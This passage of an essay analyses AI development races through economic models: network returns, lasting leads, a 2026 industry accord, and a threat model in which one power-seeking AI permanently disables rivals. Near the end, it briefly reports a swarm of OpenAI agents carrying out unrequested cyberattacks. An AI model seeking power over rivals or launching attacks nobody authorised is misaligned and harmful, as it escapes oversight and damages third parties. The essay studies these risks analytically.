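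The result fits the idea that developers respond to close or reckless rivals, but the experiment didn't test whether steep network returns make them less careful. Every pair competed for the same winner-take-all prize, and each player's risks threatened only that player. A better test would vary the loser's prize between groups (0, 25 or 50 points) and let one player's disaster wipe out both players' earnings. If prize gaps matter as much as the models imply, players should take noticeably fewer risks as the loser's prize rises.

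### Reasons to race that have nothing to do with networks

Developers might race even if connecting agents added no value. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. If a better model speeds up research on the next one, a developer has a reason to be first, however the value of a network grows with its size. Large computing clusters can also give developers a reason to be first, and governments may care most about a military lead.

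Suppose that winning the contest brings a research or military advantage worth 1,000,000 as well as a network worth 1,000,000. Each developer then spends 500,000. If a deal on interconnection removes the whole network prize from the race, each still spends 250,000. If the research or military advantage is worth 10,000,000, the deal lowers each developer's spending only from 2,750,000 to 2,500,000, so the growth law for networks hardly affects the race.

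A race between states would also make agreements harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that such a race would hamper cooperation between the United States and China on essential safety research and encourage secrecy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy about new capabilities makes pacing difficult.

Ordinary competition for customers can keep a race going too. *The Task Frontier Race* (2026) separates what a developer gains by making new tasks possible from what it gains by taking existing business from rivals. Suppose a new model creates 10,000 of new value and raises its developer's share of a 1,000,000 market from 50 to 55 per cent. The developer gains 5,500 from the new value and 50,000 from its larger share. About 90 per cent of its reward comes from business that already existed, so racing can continue even when progress has almost stopped.

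### Can a lead last?

This spending makes more sense if the winner can keep its lead. But a follower may be able to use the leader's products to catch up. If a developer uses each model to help train the next, a rival that gains access to the latest one can start from there, without paying to develop the earlier ones. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

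A leader could keep its best models to itself, limit how much customers use them or release only narrow products. But models it doesn't sell earn no revenue directly, and someone might still steal the weights.

*The Task Frontier Race* models a lead that grows when the leader adds more to it in a period than followers erase. Each period, followers erase a fraction ρ of the existing lead and the leader adds a step of size a. If only the leader invests, the lead grows until it reaches a/ρ. With a step of 10 and followers closing a quarter of the gap each period, the lead levels off at 40. If the follower takes equally large steps, the gap shrinks by a quarter each period. Low-cost followers should catch up fastest in work such as coding, where they can test the result and try again, and slowest where one mistake can do serious harm, as in choosing a medical dose.

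Developers have less reason to spend heavily on a lead that won't last. If the prize of 1,000,000 accrues evenly over ten years and the loser catches up after one year, the gap between winning and losing is 100,000. Each developer then spends 25,000 instead of 250,000. The leading models on OpenRouter change rapidly, which suggests that leads in models are often short, but an agent that stores its owner's history might keep customers for longer.

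Forecasts of a single winner usually depend on much faster progress. If capabilities double every six months, a developer with a three-month lead is about 40 per cent ahead. If they double every week, the same lead puts it ahead by a factor of about 8,000. Weekly doubling would be hard to achieve because training runs take months, and chips and electricity take time to obtain. An AI that improved its own software without retraining might face fewer delays.

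Being far ahead is also not the same as being able to stop everyone else. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, model AIs that seek power for themselves, and ask whether the first could permanently disable the next. It succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes three. A rival 15 days behind has its defence ready after 18 days and survives, but a rival 60 days behind would need 63 days and does not survive. In this model, the time AIs take to develop makes no difference if it is the same for both.

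Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a provisional case that a single winner is fairly likely. They argue that cyberattackers have an advantage when both sides invest little, because a defender has to find the weakness that the attacker will use. Large investments in defence may reverse this advantage. Their basic model has only one attacker and one defender, but several weaker powers could join forces. A leader with 40 per cent of all resources might defeat any single rival but not a coalition with the other 60 per cent. Several powers therefore seem likely to survive if progress is gradual and the leading developers are close together, though this is far from certain.

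Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that several powerful AIs would probably be safer than one, because humanity would not depend on the values of a single system. Shorter lags between developers make it more likely that several AIs will survive. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer with a small lead takes fewer precautions. A policy that helps followers catch up could therefore prevent a takeover by one AI but make the race more dangerous, unless it also narrows the gap between the prizes.

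### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have cooperated when it required little sacrifice, as when Google and Anthropic gave up some control of their agent protocols in 2025. They have found it much harder to slow down. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. That September, Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI soon agreed, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported. But Anthropic didn't commit to slowing down by itself. Its only unilateral step was to promise outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to that of employees, to check its safety practices. Amodei wants developers in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments to then seek a global agreement. He warns that some forms of coordination between companies are legally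 difficult and will need government support.

This roughly matches the models. A lab that slows down alone gives up much of its chance of winning and, in Gan's example, achieves only 27 per cent of the risk reduction that a common rule would. If all labs slow down equally, none loses its place. Amodei likewise writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

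Companies could have other motives for saying the same things. A developer that wanted to appear responsible without slowing down would also ask for a joint agreement. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

On 29 September, the chip company Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It was the companies' first joint commitment after these statements, and it didn't limit speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

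Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because it has no penalties and each lab still gains as much from speed as before. But if every lab raised its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, even though the labs would race faster. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4 per cent.

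Gan may underestimate the accord's indirect value because his model leaves out how companies detect cheating. Auditors who already work with every major developer could later check compliance with limits on speed, but they would have to share what they find, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results.

These events provide little evidence about the growth law for agent networks. Amodei's two reasons for slowing down are AI's growing role in AI research and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Neither reason depends on the value of connecting agents with different owners. If developers were racing mainly for that value, they would probably be paying shops and users to join their agent marketplaces early, and offering the most for exclusive contracts.
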